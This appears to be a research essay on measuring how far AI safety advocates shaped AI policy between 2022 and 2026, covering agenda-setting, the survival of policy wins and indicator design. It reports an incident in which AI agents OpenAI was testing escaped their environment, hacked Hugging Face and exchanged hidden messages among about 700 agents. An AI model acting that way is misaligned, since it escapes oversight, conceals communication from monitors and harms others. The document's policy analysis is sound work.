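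Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more House members to override a Trump veto. If a new safety bill never gets a vote in 2027, the threat of a veto may still be the reason, even though Republicans will no longer chair the committees.

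### Events or advocacy

Three events in 2026 drew more attention from officials than any campaign did. In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research later found that about 700 agents had cooperated in the attack and exchanged hidden messages over seven days. Coxon resigned in September, and within days the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development.

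If these events explain everything, we would expect politicians to have come up with new proposals in response. Most of the proposals were old:

| Proposal in September 2026 | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| A "kill switch" for frontier models | SB 1047, 2024 |
| Federal tests for loss of control | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 |
| A duty of care to prevent catastrophe | SB 1047, 2024 |
| A power to stop dangerous releases | SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, 2024 |

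This is what Kingdon's theory predicts. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which is very little time to write a bill from scratch. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, similarly describes the September warnings as reviving existing bills. Since safety groups sponsored SB 1047, it is fair to credit them with making several of these ideas available.

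The evidence is weaker for the duty of care. Negligence law has long used the idea, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which was before Cruz's committee, also contains such a duty. In July, parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to Cruz and Cantwell asking them to keep it in the bill, so the senators could have taken the idea from them.

Advocates also helped interpret the events. METR and Redwood, the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, both come from AI safety research. Ajeya Cotra took part in the investigation and was then due to brief senators about it. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a term safety researchers had long used for an alarming accident that people survive and might learn from.

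Not everyone drew the advocates' conclusion from these events. Alabama's attorney general treated the attack as a possible violation of consumer protection law and subpoenaed OpenAI. Nvidia and its partners cited it as evidence that defenders needed more open AI tools, because Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to contain it. Mythos had mostly led the White House to worry about cybersecurity, and the White House's secret framework covers models with advanced hacking abilities, not every model that might escape control.

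A researcher could extend the comparison of briefed and unbriefed politicians to whole legislatures, since they all learned of the Hugging Face attack at about the same time. If politicians in Britain and Canada, where ControlAI had campaigned, talked about loss of control much more after the attack than politicians in similar countries without such a campaign, the earlier advocacy would be a likely reason.

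### Two accusations of hidden influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. Agenda-setting was the most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, followed by direct advocacy (13), the capture of academic research (10), and companies' control of information (9). The experts worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals and too little on others.

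Like other measures of attributed influence, these numbers can't show how often companies succeed, and 17 interviews are too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what an industry wants without the industry having captured the regulator. A stronger test would trace one option, such as independent audits, and establish who wanted to remove it before the public saw a draft.

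The opposite accusation is that safety funders narrowed the debate first. Open Philanthropy was paying for institutes, researchers and congressional fellows before ChatGPT's release led officials to look for experts. Critics argue that when those officials asked about the dangers of AI, they heard more about extinction and bioweapons than about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions. If they are right, the funders influenced what officials wanted, in Lukes's terms, before most officials had any opinion on AI.

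*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) gives this accusation some support. It compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that focuses on AI's present harms, and concludes that all three ways of thinking can narrow the range of policies that seem possible. But the paper analyses only one text for each, and does not test whether officials had read or believed any of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is also more pessimistic than most safety groups, and was not typical of the groups that received official attention.

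Of the 11 technology bills that Lau and colleagues list as introduced only in the Senate in July 2026, just one was mainly about the safety of frontier models. Most of the rest dealt with topics such as children's safety, chatbots, privacy, competition and jobs. This suggests that the funders had not crowded out other concerns, even in the month of the Hugging Face attack, when we would expect catastrophic risk to be unusually prominent. But introducing a bill is easy, and the list doesn't show which bills senators spent time on.

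The history of licensing is hard to reconcile with either accusation in its simplest form. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of a leading AI company, told the Senate that the government should license powerful models. Licensing then largely disappeared from serious federal proposals, even though safety funders were still spending heavily, and Trump's June 2026 order expressly ruled it out. Three months later, Republican leaders in the Senate were discussing a power to block releases, which would have had much the same effect as licensing.

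## How long policy wins last

An idea can leave the agenda and come back, as licensing did, and a policy can disappear after officials adopt it. If two advocacy groups each win a safety law, and five years later one law is still in force but a new government has repealed the other, both groups score the same on a count of laws passed. The surviving law is usually better evidence of influence, because it has outlasted the politicians who sponsored it. It has probably gained a secure legal footing, people who benefit from it, or broad agreement that it should stay. But it may have survived because it required so little that nobody bothered to repeal it.

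### What happens to reforms after they pass

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms after enactment. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes them as made on behalf of the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them. AI safety laws have the same weakness. If they work, nearly everyone benefits without noticing, while a few large companies bear the costs.

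Patashnik said on a Niskanen Center podcast in 2021 that policies last longer when they create their own supporters, divide their opponents and lead companies to make investments that are hard to undo. Political scientists call this positive feedback. Medicare, for example, has millions of pensioners to defend it. SB 53 has far fewer natural defenders, though some people now work on carrying it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on implementing the law, and one of the paper's co-authors has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

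Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) note in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that opponents can undo a policy without repealing it, either by denying a programme resources or by passing a new policy that makes the old one ineffective. A federal law overriding state AI rules would make SB 53 ineffective without changing its text.

On the podcast Patashnik also summarised a study of federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. In its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of being altered or ended, and a 1% chance of being ended outright. At those rates, after three years about 87% of programmes would be unchanged and 97% would still exist.

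The evidence on whether bipartisan support protects a law is mixed. Patashnik cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead showing that Congress is less likely to repeal a law if members of both parties voted for it. But *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008), which studied amendments, found that laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. The findings are compatible because amending a law is different from repealing it. A compromise may give both parties reasons to keep a law but also to continue changing it.

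In *How long do policy changes matter*, Zach Freitas-Groff summarises his study of more than 800 state policies put to close American referendums since 1900. Chance partly determines the result of a very close vote, so the policies that barely failed show roughly what would have happened to those that barely passed if they had lost. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, but so were just under 40% of those that barely failed, because later voters or legislators had adopted them. Winning the vote therefore made a difference of about 40 percentage points, half of what the survival rate alone would suggest. Similarly, if California would have passed something like SB 53 by 2030 anyway, the law's survival after 2030 would be weak evidence of its sponsors' influence.

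Freitas-Groff found no evidence for the feedback theory, which holds that policies create their own support. He argues instead that policies last because people stop paying attention after a vote. This suggests that AI safety laws may be less durable, since attention to AI has kept growing. He also found that policies were less durable if they had received more news coverage beforehand or directly affected more people.

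### Why Biden's order did not last

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the executive order on AI. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the AI order and to undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

Presidents usually leave their predecessors' orders in place, though they can cancel them with a signature. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended an earlier analysis by Thrower (2017), *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, and examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The average chance of revocation in the next presidential term was 11%, and a change of party raised it by about 4.5 percentage points.

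These rates may be too low for the present. The data end before Trump's second term, and he cancelled far more orders on his first day in 2025 than in 2017, when he revoked eleven of Obama's. But Biden's AI order was also a specific target, since the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. The platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and did not mention safety tests. Advocates may have lost the testing rules because of objections that were mostly to other parts of the order.

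How long an order lasts also depends on its type. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of orders that directly move, release or assign government property or staff, and 30% of orders whose effects a successor can more easily reverse. Biden's order mostly told agencies to write guidance and collect information, so a successor could stop most of the work. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule on reporting by AI developers, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office.

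Some effects of Biden's order outlasted it. California legislators kept using its compute threshold, and the US institute kept testing models. *Persistent unilateral action* offers a theory of how this can happen. A group too weak to get a law passed may need a sympathetic president to act alone first, and opposition may soften once the policy is in place. It is unclear whether the order softened AI companies' opposition in this way. Companies published safety frameworks and shared models with the government before any state required them to, but most had promised to do so before Biden signed the order.

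### A register of wins

The register below lists the wins used to measure durability. A policy counts as a win if AI safety advocates publicly supported it, it deals at least partly with catastrophic risk from frontier models, and a government or a group of companies formally adopted it. The register leaves out budgets and appointments. Each win is counted from when officials signed or announced it, except the EU law, which is counted from when it entered into force.

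| Win | Legal form | Start | Later changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Ended |
| US AI Safety Institute | Government office | 1 November 2023 | Renamed June 2025 and again in 2026 | Operating |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Government office | 2 November 2023 | Renamed February 2025 | Operating |
| Testing promises at Bletchley Park | Company commitment | 2 November 2023 | None formal | Companies still submit models |
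| Frontier safety commitments, Seoul | Company commitment | 21 May 2024 | None formal | Standing, unevenly kept |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Legislation | 1 August 2024 | Duties began August 2025 | In force |
| SB 53, California | Legislation | 29 September 2025 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Legislation | December 2025 | Agreed amendments, 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
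| SB 315, Illinois | Legislation | 6 July 2026 | None | Starts in 2027 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the same three state laws. The amendments to the RAISE Act don't count as a later loss because Governor Hochul negotiated them before she signed the act.

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Several missed the publication deadline. Nobody can repeal these promises, and a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, so the fact that a promise is still formally in place is very weak evidence that companies are keeping it.

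The EU AI Act is easy to misclassify because its parts have different timetables. Its duties for general-purpose models include assessing and reducing "systemic" risks from the most powerful ones, the part that matters most to safety advocates. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties began on 2 August as planned, although a code of practice explaining how to meet them had come out about ten weeks late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It did not propose to move the start of the general-purpose duties, and its power to fine companies for breaching them took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. A researcher should therefore not record "EU delays AI Act" as a defeat for safety advocates, since the delay applies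 to rules that mostly address other concerns.

### Estimating survival

Eight of the nine wins (89%) were still standing in December 2026. This is too flattering, because the Illinois law is only five months old and has had little time to fail. Statisticians call such cases censored: we know that the law has lasted at least five months, but not how much longer it will last. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to measure patients' survival, deals with this by counting each case only up to the age it has reached:

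S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n)

S(t) is the estimated share of wins that last beyond age t. The product covers every age up to t at which a win ended. For each of those ages, d is the number of wins that ended at that age, and n is the number that reached it without ending earlier.

Biden's order ended after 14.7 months. On 5 December 2026, SB 53 was 14.2 months old, the RAISE Act about 11.5 and the Illinois law 5, so the estimate for that age excludes them. Of the six wins that reached 14.7 months, only Biden's order ended then, so the estimated share of wins that last longer is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If we count the renamed institutes as having survived, no other win has ended, and the estimate stays at 83% up to 37 months.

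If we treat renaming as an ending, two more wins drop out:

| Age in months | Event | n if renaming counts as an ending | S(t) if renamed institutes survive | S(t) if renaming counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | Trump revokes Biden's order | 6 | 83% | 83% |
| 15.4 | Britain renames its institute | 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 19.1 | The US renames its institute | 4 | 83% | 50% |

The last figure is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the coding of two name changes moves the answer by 33 percentage points. A compromise that counts only the American institute as ended, because its mandate changed more than the British one's, gives 67%.

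Under either rule, the advocates' six wins have done worse than the federal programmes in Berry, Burden and Howell's study. If we count only outright endings, five of the six (83%) survived, compared with about 97% of programmes after three years. If we also count alterations, three (50%) survived, compared with 87% of programmes. But with so few wins, a single ending accounts for the first gap. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 54% to 100% around the 83% figure and 10% to 90% around the 50% figure.

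Small changes to the register also affect the estimate. On 21 December 2026, SB 53 will reach the age at which Biden's order ended. If it is still in force after that date, this alone will raise n to seven and the estimate to 86%. If the register included appointments, Collin Burns's four days as head of CAISI would count as a win, and adding it would lower the current estimate from 83% to 75%. People who compile a list like this from memory are likely to forget short-lived wins, which makes survival look better than it was.

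The margin of error also holds only if wins end independently. The three state laws could all end on the same day if Congress passed a law like the Senate bill that Stan described in September, which would have overridden state AI laws. If such a law had passed on 5 December and ended all three, the estimate would have fallen from 83% to 56%. The advocates might still have gained overall, because the Senate bill would also have let the government block unsafe models.

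### Survival by legal form

The register doesn't contain enough evidence to conclude that legislation is much safer than executive orders. All four pieces of legislation are still in force and the only executive order, Biden's, is not, but only the EU law has lasted longer than that order, which was also still in force at 14 months.

| Legal form | Wins | Standing, if renamed institutes survive | Standing, if renaming counts as an ending | Wins older than 14.7 months |
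|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 1 | 0 | 0 | None (ended at that age) |
| Government office | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Company commitment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Legislation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The wins have also faced different risks. Biden's order did not survive the change to a president from the other party. The US institute did, although no law protected it, and the British institute survived Labour's victory over the Conservatives in July 2024. In January 2027, California will get its first new governor since SB 53 became law.

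A researcher could therefore count the threats a policy has survived rather than the months it has lasted. SB 53 has survived at least three since Newsom signed it: the attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill, Trump's order of December 2025 and the Senate talks of 2026. Its defenders included officials with no particular interest in superintelligence. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general signed a letter against the defence bill provision (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They were protecting their states' power to make and enforce laws, with children's safety as a leading example. Catastrophic-risk laws benefit from this coalition, but they might lose its support if Congress exempted state child-safety laws and overrode the rest.

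### Whether a surviving law does anything

A mild law may survive because companies can tolerate it, while a strong one attracts lawsuits and repeal campaigns. If this is common, a law's long survival could be a sign that advocates won very little. This pattern would also skew the register toward milder laws, because the strongest bills, such as SB 1047, may never become law and so never be recorded as wins.

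AI companies have gone to court against state laws they object to. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing a law on disclosing training data, and in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act. No company seems to have filed a similar case against SB 53. Companies may think they would lose, or SB 53 may burden them too little to justify a lawsuit.

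Freitas-Groff's referendum data provide some evidence against the general theory. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also used official forecasts of its effect on public finances. Neither measure predicted how long policies lasted, so the policies that survived were not all trivial. But his data mostly cover older policy topics, and few of those policies had such wealthy and concentrated opponents.

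To tell a harmless law from an effective one, a researcher can record how far it has gone in practice:

- 0: its duties have not started.
- 1: its duties apply and officials can enforce them.
- 2: companies have filed what it requires, or officials have acted against a company that did not.
- 3: a company has changed a model, a test or a release because of it.

Biden's order reached at least level 2, because the White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the order to make developers report on their most powerful systems. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law are still at 0. Biden's order, the only win that has clearly ended, therefore did more in its 15 months than two of the surviving wins have done so far. Neither version of the survival estimate can show this difference.

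New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its new AI oversight office was still small in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened a registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a separate team to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Having staff and a portal in place would make the law slightly harder to abandon.

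SB 53 has reached level 2, because the largest developers have published frameworks. This isn't enough for level 3, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had frameworks before the law existed and might have published much the same documents without it. Companies that had never published a framework are a better test, as are any changes a company made to its framework shortly before January 2026.

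The first accusation of a violation came within weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. The accusation shows that outsiders are using the published frameworks to check on companies, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law or that the state thinks it did.

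The Hugging Face attack was a harder test, because it was close to the kind of event that led advocates to ask for incident reports. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener said it had been a mistake to settle for the narrower law. His criticism supports the view that SB 53 survived partly because it was mild, although he has a reason to defend his original bill.

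California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

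The front page of *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. If the suit succeeds, California could impose stricter safety practices on a frontier developer through laws that no AI safety advocate asked for. A researcher who counted enforcement only under the laws in the register would miss this result, and one who credited it to SB 53 would overstate the advocates' influence.

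Compliance will remain hard to measure from outside because companies send their incident reports to the states in confidence. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes a secure channel through which states could exchange the reports, but the public still would not see them. SB 53 does require California to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. A summary with no incidents could mean that companies had behaved safely, that they had failed to report, or that what went wrong did not meet the reporting threshold.

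## Comparing the indicators across 2022 to 2026

California's first incident summaries, when published, can't be compared with 2022, because no state required such reports then. Other indicators do go back to 2022, but much else changed over the same years, so a rise or fall in an indicator may have little to do with the advocates.

### What changed apart from the advocacy

ChatGPT's release brought more political activity of every kind on AI, so almost any group with something to say about AI would have got more attention. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports that state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, and its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 1,208 in 2025.

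Party control of the federal government also changed during this period. In 2022 Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress. Republicans took over the House in January 2023, and the Senate and the presidency in January 2025. Committee chairs choose most witnesses, so an advocate making the same arguments may get fewer invitations to testify after an election. Differences between 2023 and 2025 may therefore reflect the change of president as well as the advocates' efforts. Comparing 2025 with 2026 avoids this problem but covers only a short period.

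AI also improved over this period. In 2022, advocates who warned that AI might escape human control were asking officials to imagine it. By autumn 2026, officials could read about the attack on Hugging Face. If more officials now agree with the advocates, that evidence may have persuaded them. There were also more advocates, since neither ControlAI's British campaign nor Public First existed in 2022. If twice as many groups hold twice as many meetings in total, the movement has more access, but the average group holds no more meetings than before.

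"AI safety" can mean different things in different years. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, it meant the dangers of frontier models. By 2026, state legislators were also passing laws to protect children from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 14 such laws in the first half of the year. A keyword search for AI and safety would find both subjects, so a large increase in results could have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

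Finally, governments changed what they publish. The European Commission used to disclose only the lobby meetings of commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. It extended the rule to all managers from 1 January 2025 (EU Transparency Register, *Commission adopts new transparency measures*, 2024). *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) reports 5,813 meetings in the first few months of the new Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar period under the old one. The new rule covers about 1,100 more officials, so much of the increase may be meetings that would previously have gone unpublished. A researcher could count only meetings held by officials whom both rules cover. But the Commission has also stopped labelling meetings by topic, which makes it harder to find the ones about AI.

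The White House visitor logs, which the Biden administration published voluntarily, stopped being released in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025) reports that the law keeps such logs from the public until five years after a president leaves office. A graph of advocates' recorded visits would therefore fall to zero that month, even if they kept visiting as often as before.

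### Which indicators can be compared

In this table, "sound" means that the indicator measures the same thing throughout the period. It doesn't mean that advocates caused the change.

| Indicator | Source | What changed | Denominator to use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Congressional witness lists | Many more AI witnesses, different chairs | All AI witnesses at the same committees | Sound with adjustment |
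| Meetings with EU officials | Commission disclosures | More officials must disclose | AI meetings held by the same ranks | Sound with adjustment |
| White House visits | Visitor logs | Publication stopped in 2025 | None available | Unsound |
| Meetings that advocates report | Groups' own reports | More groups, all needing funds | All AI meetings, which nobody records | Unsound |
| Lobbying | House disclosure filings | AI became a common subject | All lobbyist-client pairs working on AI | Sound with adjustment |
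| Election spending | FEC filings | The main AI networks began in 2025 | All AI election spending | Unsound |
| Bill text | Drafts and published proposals | Earlier laws became templates | All provisions the advocates asked for | Sound with adjustment |
| Appointments | Government announcements | New posts, new president | All senior AI posts, which nobody seems to have counted | Unsound |
| Institute funding | Budgets | No institutes before 2023, then new mandates | The parent agency's AI budget | Sound with adjustment, from 2024 |
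| Officials' language | Parliamentary records | More speakers, shifting vocabulary | Passages about AI by the same speakers | Sound with adjustment |
| Nondecisions | Leaks and interviews | More reporters covering AI | All proposals that never surfaced, which nobody can list | Unsound |
| Survival of wins | Register of wins | Wins have different ages | Wins that reached the same age | Sound with adjustment |
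| Legal duties in force | Statutes and orders | Nothing in the way governments record them | None needed | Sound |

Some of the unsound comparisons could improve. Researchers could count the senior AI posts for each year and classify the people who held them. The election networks will have a baseline by 2028. The visitor logs will eventually become public, but not in time to help measure influence this decade.

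### Shares in place of counts

A group's share of witnesses corrects for the growth of AI politics, as the rate of catastrophic-risk language does for speeches. Stanford HAI's mixed category of "other" witnesses, which includes civil society and non-profit groups, made up 28% of AI witnesses in the Congress of 2021–22 and 38% in 2025. If the 28% also held for 2022 alone, the number of these witnesses rose almost eightfold, from about five of 18 in 2022 to 39 of 102 in 2025, while their share rose by only about a third.

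Industry's share of witnesses rose from 28% to 37% over the same period, so the "other" witnesses gained on government officials and academics but only kept pace with companies. The "other" category also includes many people who aren't AI safety advocates.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026) found that state bills on AI and health rose from 15 to 168 in two years. As with speeches, growth in another subject lowers catastrophic risk's share of bills even if nobody has lost interest in catastrophic risk. The share therefore measures competition for attention better than it measures the advocates' effect on policy.

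The total should also include only comparable items. MultiState counted 144 state AI laws in 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make up 1.4% of them, but 67 of the 144 dealt with deepfakes and 27 contained no mandates. Only 28 put specific duties on private developers or users of AI. The two frontier-model laws make up 7% of those 28, which is a fairer figure, although SB 53 still counts the same as a rule for a single profession.

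Counts of state AI laws can be compared across years only if they come from the same tracker. For 2024, MultiState counted 99 laws, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 131. For 2025, MultiState counted 144, Stanford HAI 150 and Brennen 159. The increase is 45% using MultiState's figures and 15% using the two Stanford reports, but mixing trackers can give anything from 10% to 61%. Tanglis and O'Grady warn of a similar problem in comparing their lobbying data with Public Citizen's previous report, which left out data centres.

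### Following the same people

Shares don't help if the people have changed. Suppose a committee has 20 members, and the number who have publicly worried about catastrophic AI risk doubles from four to eight. This invented table separates those who served throughout from those who left and their replacements:

| | Seats | Worried in 2022 | Worried in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same member in both years | 12 | 3 | 4 |
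| Different member | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Only one of the four additional worried members changed their mind. The other three were newcomers whom voters elected or party leaders assigned to the committee. Advocates might have helped to elect them, but a researcher would have to look for evidence of that in election campaigns rather than in briefings.

To build a panel like this for Congress, a researcher would list everyone who served from January 2022 to December 2026 and collect each member's statements from 2022 and 2026. Labellers would apply one written rule to all the statements, preferably without seeing names or dates. The researcher would then compare each member's 2026 statements with their 2022 statements.

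A comparison of members of Congress in 2022 and 2026 should count silence separately from doubt and concern. *What Washington Says About AGI* found no substantial quotes about AI from many members, and presumably even more would have had none in 2022. If the researcher dropped anyone who was silent in either year, the panel would consist mostly of people who were interested in AI before ChatGPT. If silence counted as a lack of concern, a member who had worried privately for years and first said so after 2022 would appear to have changed their mind. It is safer to report how many members moved from silence to concern, from doubt to concern, and in the opposite directions.

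The study's code is public and cheap to run, so the harder task is finding and dating old statements.

A panel of members also gets less representative with time. Members who last five years tend to hold safe seats, and their growing seniority gives them more chances to speak about everything. Turnover will shrink the panel further in January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported the day after the election that Democrats had flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats. A panel of committees lasts longer. By counting witnesses only at committees that held AI hearings in both years, a researcher can avoid mistaking a new committee's interest for better access to the old ones, though the chairs may still have changed.

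### Comparing with another AI cause

Another approach is to compare catastrophic risk with a cause that went through the same boom in AI politics. Economists call the calculation difference-in-differences. If R is an outcome for catastrophic risk and K is the same outcome for the comparison cause, the estimate is

(R₂₀₂₆ − R₂₀₂₂) − (K₂₀₂₆ − K₂₀₂₂)

Suppose we count the hearings in a legislature that discussed each subject. All of these figures are invented:

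| Subject | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 4 | 14 | +10 |
| Child safety and AI | 20 | 40 | +20 |

The estimate is 10 − 20 = −10. If catastrophic risk had gained as many hearings as child safety, it would have had 24 in 2026, ten more than it actually had. But it started from a much lower base. Child safety hearings doubled, and if catastrophic risk hearings had also doubled, there would have been eight, six fewer than there actually were. Absolute and proportional changes therefore give opposite answers here. Either comparison is defensible, so the researcher should choose between them before seeing the result.

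The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the advocates' campaign, the indicator for catastrophic risk would have grown by the same amount (or in the same proportion) as the indicator for the comparison cause. Because children's groups were campaigning too, an estimate of zero would suggest that the safety advocates did about as well as those groups, given everything else that was happening. It wouldn't show that the advocates had no influence.

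There are several reasons to doubt the assumption in AI politics. Trump's order of December 2025 made an exception for child safety, which Brennen suggests may have softened the order's chilling effect on child-safety laws. Two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 did so in the first half of 2026. Two states adopted broad frontier-model laws in 2025, and only Illinois had followed by early July 2026. The federal government's different treatment of the two subjects is a more likely explanation for this gap than the advocates' campaign. But the formula gives (1 − 2) − (14 − 2) = −13, which would mean that the campaign had prevented 13 laws.

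The causes also affect each other. Children's groups helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and its defeat also protected laws on catastrophic risk. The causes can also compete. If a committee has time for only one more hearing and changes its topic from child safety to catastrophic risk, the first term rises by one and the second falls by one, so the formula counts a single hearing twice. Specific events can also break the assumption. A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot draws attention to child safety, while an attack by escaped AI agents draws it to loss of control.

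Researchers usually test for parallel trends by checking whether the two causes moved together before the campaign began. With only 18 AI witnesses on all subjects in 2022, there is little earlier trend to check.

Copyright would be a poor guide to state legislation, because it is mostly federal law and much of the copyright fight over AI takes place in court, though it is a possible comparison and the December order made no exception for it. Child safety has enough state bills for a comparison. The Public Utility Center, University of Florida (2026), counted 72 in a preliminary tally for 2025. Using several causes and publishing all the estimates would be best. If catastrophic risk gained on child safety, copyright and health, something peculiar to one of them could not explain the result.

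### Combining the indicators

It is tempting to combine everything into one index of influence. The usual method is to put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. In this invented example, two analysts agree on every score but not on the weights:

| Indicator | 2023 | 2025 | First analyst's weight | Second analyst's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to federal officials | 60 | 40 | 30% | 10% |
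| Federal policy | 50 | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| State policy | 10 | 60 | 20% | 60% |
| **Index, first analyst** | **45** | **29** | | |
| **Index, second analyst** | **27** | **43** | | |

The first analyst concludes that the advocates lost 16 points, and the second that they gained 16. The first might reasonably argue that the federal government has far more power over AI companies. The second might just as reasonably reply that a state law binds companies, whereas much federal policy consisted of orders that the next president could revoke.

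If access has a weight of 20%, the index shows a gain when state policy has more than 40% of the weight and a loss when it has less. Publishing this break-even point is more honest than publishing a single index, because readers can see how much weight they would have to give state policy to conclude that influence grew. The indicators moved in different directions from 2023 to 2025, so the weights can determine whether the index rises or falls. If every indicator had moved in the same direction, the weights would affect only the size of the change.

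An index that includes both money and access also partly counts the same thing twice, because donors get meetings more easily. Adding up scores lets a hundred extra meetings offset the repeal of a law. If an indicator in the index disappears, as the visitor logs did, the analyst has to drop it from every year or guess the missing values.

### When groups aim at the indicator

Indicators can lose their meaning because people start to care about them. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that using a measure to make decisions creates pressure to corrupt it, an idea often called Campbell's law. If a funder judged AI safety groups by how many meetings they hold, for example, the groups could easily raise that number. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate from the Center for AI Safety describes going from a few meetings in 2023 to between 60 and 80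 after sending a mass email to technology policy staff. Most of the people at those meetings were fairly junior.

In another invented example, a group has 1,000 hours of staff time. A first meeting with a junior aide takes two hours and has a 0.1% chance of changing a clause in a bill. Working through a draft with a committee's lawyers takes 40 hours and has a 4% chance.

| Strategy | Contacts | Clauses changed, on average |
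|---|---|---|
| Junior aides only | 500 | 0.5 |
| Committee lawyers only | 25 | 1 |

The first strategy produces 20 times as many contacts to report but half as much influence. This can happen even when everyone reports honestly. GSDRC's *The effectiveness of measuring influence*, a research summary for the British government, notes that a preference for quantitative metrics tends to shift attention towards activities and outputs. The election networks tend to back likely winners, which could be a similar response to donors who look at success rates.

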